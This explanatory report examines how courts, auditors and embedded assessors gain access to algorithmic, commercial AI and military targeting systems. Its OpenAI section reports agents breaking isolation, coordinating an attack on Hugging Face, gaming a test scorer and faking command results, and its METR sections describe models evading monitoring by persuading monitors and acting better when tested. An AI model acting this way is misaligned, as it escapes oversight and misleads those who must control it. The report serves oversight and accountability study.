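| Loomis | The defendant saw his answers and scores, but not the weights | The trade secret stayed protected | Sentence in 2013, final state ruling in 2016 |
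| Houston | The teachers saw their scores, but could not recalculate them | The trade secret stayed protected | Lawsuit in 2014, ruling and settlement in 2017 |
| C-203/22 | CK won a right to an explanation | An authority or court sees the disputed material and decides what to pass on | First Austrian court decision in 2019, EU ruling in 2025 |
| South African grant | The challengers relied on the published rules and their effects | None needed for published rules | High Court ruling in 2025, followed by an application for leave to appeal |

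In Houston and South Africa, challengers won rulings against the way an authority used a system, even though they had not obtained its code. Challenging a system's use can protect people sooner than seeking its code, but it leaves open whether the software contains other mistakes. Civio sought BOSCO's code because it wanted to look for such mistakes. It found the known errors without the code, so the case does not yet show how many more a full reading would uncover.

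Five well-known cases are also a poor guide to what usually happens when someone asks for access, because most disputes never reach judgment. Some operators cooperate, as Amsterdam did with its fraud model, and others relent when a lawsuit looks likely, as Rotterdam did. Many people who are refused presumably give up, since few can afford to litigate for seven years. An operator that expects to lose can also settle or withdraw its system before a court sets a precedent.

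Leaving out these cases can make access look easier or harder to get than it is. Suppose 200 people ask for the code of a public system. Forty receive it at once, 150 give up after a refusal, and ten sue, of whom four win. Someone who read only the judgments would put the success rate at 40 percent, but 44 of the 200, or 22 percent, got the code. If 120 had received the code at once and 70 had given up, the judgments would be the same, but the true rate would be 62 percent.

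## Outside reviewers at AI companies and in a military investigation

A court can order a public body to hand over code. This power helps less when a hospital or a city relies on a commercial language model, because the customer usually has only an interface. The developer keeps the weights, the training data and the records of how the model behaves inside the company. An auditor can still edit a patient's case and see whether the model's advice changes, but needs the developer's consent to examine how the company trained the model or monitors it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave some outsiders access on terms the companies largely controlled.

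### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments of AI companies relied on public information and public products. Companies that gave assessors more access usually did so under individual contracts. The terms were rarely made public, and the company could influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. The paper proposes audits based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence their findings deserve.

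| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
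| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine models that only the company's staff use, since these can do harm before any customer sees them. Findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days.

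At the levels feasible so far, a company that tried to deceive its auditors might succeed. A cryptographic proof of which model ran would prevent one kind of deception, but it wouldn't reveal that an incident report was missing. The proposal also focuses on safety and security. Auditors could examine a model that gives false medical information, but they wouldn't be expected to decide whether a hospital should count heavy drinking against a patient.

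Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a professional interest in increasing demand for this work. The paper partly addresses this by proposing an official body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents could exploit known software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week later, and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the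 test.

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. The three took no payment.

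The reviewers' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation, and its planned remedies. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

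OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they questioned nine of its researchers. But they could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not query it either. The reviewers therefore couldn't rerun an agent with one instruction changed, which would have been the most direct test of why it joined the attack.

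They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The finding about motive depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can omit what drove a choice. But the messages also support the finding, because by 10 July, before the attack took over the board, most of them were about ways to trick the scorer.

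OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice, which considerably improved the evidence. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that helped without breaking in themselves. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a search for any contact with the message board. To test whether this set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Auditors can use the same check wherever an operator chooses the files, if there is a second record to sample from.

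The agents under investigation had controlled some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained faked results, because agents had worked out how to appear to run one command while running another. The reviewers found only fakes that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones.

The reviewers also had far too much to read in six days, since transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. They had little alternative to delegating most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. An auditor with more time could at least have had a model from another developer repeat part of the work.

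OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and the reviewers marked the omission. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach and add that the incident did not trigger California's reporting law, which covers only narrowly defined events such as deaths and injuries. OpenAI therefore gave outsiders more than that law required, but it also decided which questions they could answer.

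### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has asked METR to review its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In a March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR would also have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

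Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined a similar claim about Anthropic's models as of 15 July. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

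The review, published on 20 October, agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers intend). METR also doubted that the report's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes one reason. To estimate whether models could evade its internal monitoring, Anthropic had tested how well they conceal things. The test missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and models used tactics of this kind in later incidents.

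The private report also contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have agreed with METR that risk was low, but for a much worse reason. The reason matters because a safety argument based on what models can't do stops holding when they become more capable.

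In November, METR published two more documents after what it calls a high-access assessment. They examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a possible early sign that AI development could become hard to control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

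*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to two.

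This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it did this because confidential details could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. But it also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check which one fits best. The October review was subject to a veto, yet nothing was removed from it, so the contract alone doesn't reliably indicate how much evidence the public will see.

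### The terms for embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR. Six METR staff received company equipment, office space and internal tools. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with four organisations.

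| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Scope | About the same access as the company's own risk team, except for a few categories | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, independently |
| Redaction | Information in categories defined in advance | Confidential information |
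| Delay | None reported | OpenAI may request one |

The information Anthropic withholds includes customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. Employee-like access is therefore not necessarily white-box access. Anthropic can make exceptions, but it considers the architecture seldom relevant to risk and thinks a leak would be especially damaging because the assessors also work with other companies.

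Other evaluators have weaker rights. 春夏冬 explains that Anthropic sorts them into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic selects the information and must approve publication. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval and can say whether they think a redaction was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has the same publication rights and more access. Even in that tier, Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category that it may redact, but under the EU ruling on trade secrets, an authority or a court decides.

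OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both claims could be correct, because that pledge doesn't specify employee-level access.

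With an agreed scope, an assessor can design a repeatable test for one well-defined question, and readers know what the assessor did not examine. But an agreed scope is a weak way to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about, and finding those problems is the main reason for putting someone inside the company.

### Staff who talk to reviewers

Assessors also need employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

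The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies, the messages to METR and the findings of the investigation. A company may have good reason to discipline someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with a trusted reviewer. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less, and an assessor can't easily detect what they withhold. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. That instruction helps, but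 a written list of what staff may disclose would protect them better in a later dispute.

### Close access and independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

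METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. A captured reviewer would have been unlikely to write that Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, or that its models might have crossed a warning threshold. But critical findings don't prove that the reviewer has reported everything, and they don't give METR the power to make the company act. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority and the bank can't ask them to leave.

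Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, because the pooled or government fund it would prefer does not exist. Anthropic is discussing arrangements in which METR and other nonprofits would fund part of the work themselves.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even independent researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may simply have learned to do well on the available tests. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, and wants companies to publish evidence so that experts can develop standards together. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal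 AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Cotra's argument is strongest for claims about catastrophic risk, where two well-informed experts can interpret the same evidence differently. For these claims, a second team should see the unredacted evidence and write its own conclusion. One embedded assessor may be enough to verify an easier claim, such as that the company logs every use of a model. Experiments on access suggest that outsiders who can only query a model can also do useful work, particularly on average differences between groups, so companies have little reason to treat a few insiders as a substitute for wider testing.

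### The strike on a school in Minab

Military AI systems are kept secret, as AI companies' systems are, and they are used in decisions about who lives and dies. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran.

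Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and all three could be true. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, so outsiders know that AI assisted the campaign but not what it contributed to the choice of this building.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That is a weaker claim than saying evidence shows it wasn't at fault. "At fault" is also ambiguous, because Maven might have displayed an old entry exactly as designed, and an expert could still criticise a design that gave no warning of the entry's age.

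Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). If he doesn't know, an assessor embedded at Anthropic might not be able to find out either, because the decisive records may exist only on military systems.

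An auditor would have to check the claim of human approval against records. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. This doesn't show that anyone spent only 86 seconds on the school, because many people can work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets before the war. An outside expert would need the following records.

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| What did the military believe the building was? | Every version of the target file, with dated images and sources, and the list of protected sites |
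| What did Maven contribute? | Its version, the data it used, and whether it proposed, ranked or only displayed the target |
| Did Claude process information about the target? | The prompts and replies, with the model version and its instructions |
| What did people check? | Times of each review and approval, and what the reviewers had on screen |
| Did anyone object? | Warnings, who received them and what they did next |
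| Did the weapon hit its intended target? | Mission data and the damage assessment |

With an archived copy of the system, the expert could also rerun the case. Suppose Maven had recommended the building as a target when an old entry in its data still listed it as a military site. The expert would replace that entry with a current one identifying the building as a school and leave everything else unchanged. If Maven no longer recommended the building, the outdated entry had been decisive, and the expert would then ask why nobody had updated it. If Maven still recommended it, the system had a more serious fault. To learn how often such errors occur, the expert would need to check a random sample of the other targets.

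The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 support keeping such records. One principle requires systems to be traceable, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation", so that relevant personnel understand the technology. It does not give outsiders access or require the Pentagon to publish what an audit finds. The Pentagon could comply by letting its own staff examine Maven, and the public would still have no way to check Palantir's statement.

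Outside experts with security clearances could audit the files privately in a secure room, then publish their conclusion and a list of the records they were refused. They could determine whether the approvals followed the military's rules, but not how certain a commander should be about a building before ordering a strike.
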